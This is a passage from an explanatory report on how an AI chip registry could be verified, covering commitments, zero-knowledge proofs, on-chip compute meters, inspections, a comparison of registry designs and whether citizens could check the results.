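Here *r* is a secret random number, *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime, much as a clock wraps around at 12. Multiplying the commitments adds the hidden numbers, because *g*^20,000 × *g*^35,000 = *g*^55,000. In the example, the registrar announces the four holders' total of 123,000 chips and the sum of their four random numbers. Anyone can then check that these two sums produce the product of the four commitments, without learning how the chips are divided among the holders.

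A dishonest registrar could still add a fake entry of minus 23,000 and announce a total of 100,000. To rule this out, the registrar would give a zero-knowledge proof that no hidden number is negative.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs so that a state can show its hidden inventory obeys a treaty's limits. Each side could later challenge past commitments and ask to see selected entries. A chip registrar could similarly prove that no company had more chips than the law allowed, or that no serial number appeared twice.

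Even if the proof hides the details, the total can still reveal something about owners' holdings. The AI developer with 60,000 chips would know that the other three had 63,000 between them. The registrar could reveal less by proving only that the total was under an agreed limit of, say, 150,000.

No proof of this kind can show that the entries match real chips, so somebody has to go and count them. If Tarn had 20,000 chips and registered 12,000, the total would be 8,000 too low and the proof would still work. The proof would also still work if nobody had registered an entire cluster.

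### Checking the chips in confidence

Inspectors could start counting chips now, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that they also install cameras to make sure the chips stay where they are. Finding out what the chips are doing without seeing a company's models or code is much harder.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify compliance. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Each could in principle verify compliance alone, so the others could still work if one failed. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get around the hardware until researchers solve many problems.

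*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties most need are the least mature. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. A proposed design would add 10,000 small security circuits of under 40,000 transistors each, which is about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The hardest part is making the meter difficult to tamper with. Developing one would take an estimated 18 months to four years, and getting it into enough chips would take another four years. If work began now, the meter would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

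Simpler methods are closer to being ready for use. Software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart think one version of a secure processor that could be attached to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test.

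Unlike publication, these checks could catch forbidden work on properly registered chips. But the public would learn only what the inspectors chose to announce.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What outsiders could detect | Help to attackers and rivals | Cost | Whom outsiders have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | False owners, missing sites, wrong quantities | Most | Low to run, but owners may resist reporting | Whoever checks the entries on site |
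| Some fields | False owners and large errors in quantity | Small if readers can't rejoin the lists | Low | The registrar, for the closed fields |
| Delayed release | The same as the fields released, but late | Less for rivals, little less for attackers | Low | The registrar, until release |
| Approved researchers | Patterns across many entries | Small unless somebody leaks | Moderate: vetting, secure computers, checks on results | The registrar and the researchers |
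| Totals | Very little | Small if the registrar applies the rules well | Moderate | The registrar |
| Commitments | Later changes to entries | Almost none until someone opens an entry | Low | Inspectors, for whether entries are true |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Totals that don't match the entries | Only what the proven fact reveals | Moderate, with specialist design | Inspectors, for whether entries are true |
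| Confidential checks of chips | Nothing directly | Small if the devices are secure | High, with years of research | Inspectors and the makers of the devices |

A registrar could combine several of these methods. For example, it could publish a total for each country with a proof that the total came from the committed entries. An approved researcher could also check that the file in the laboratory matched the published hash, which would show that the registrar hadn't given researchers an altered version.

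### Whether citizens could check any of this

Few people can check a zero-knowledge proof. If residents near Zaragoza asked whether their local data centre had reported all its chips, and the registrar gave them a 64-character string and some software, they would have to trust whoever told them what it meant. Officials would also choose which facts to prove. A registrar could prove every month that no company had broken the legal limit without ever mentioning that one company was just below it.

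A defender of these methods could reply that citizens could at least choose which experts to rely on, since a university, a newspaper or an opposition party could run the same calculation on the published values without official permission. Even if the register were fully public, most people would rely on journalists to read it.

The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), suggests something similar for nuclear missiles. A state that promised to limit its missiles could commit to a list of its silos, use public random numbers to choose some of them, and show by satellite that those silos are empty. The procedure and software would be public, so others could repeat the check.

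This reply works well for the arithmetic but less well for the chips. A satellite can look into an open silo but not through the roof of a data centre, so somebody has to go inside to check the chips. *Smart treaties* (2025), a study of international agreements that would run as computer programs, similarly argues that automatic enforcement is hardly possible and that a trusted third party would still have to settle disputes. Citizens who distrusted the inspectors would have little reason to believe the entries, even if the mathematics were sound.

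A proof also can't satisfy citizens who want to know how much compute Google has. The registrar could prove that Google was below a limit, but citizens who thought the limit was too high would still need the number.
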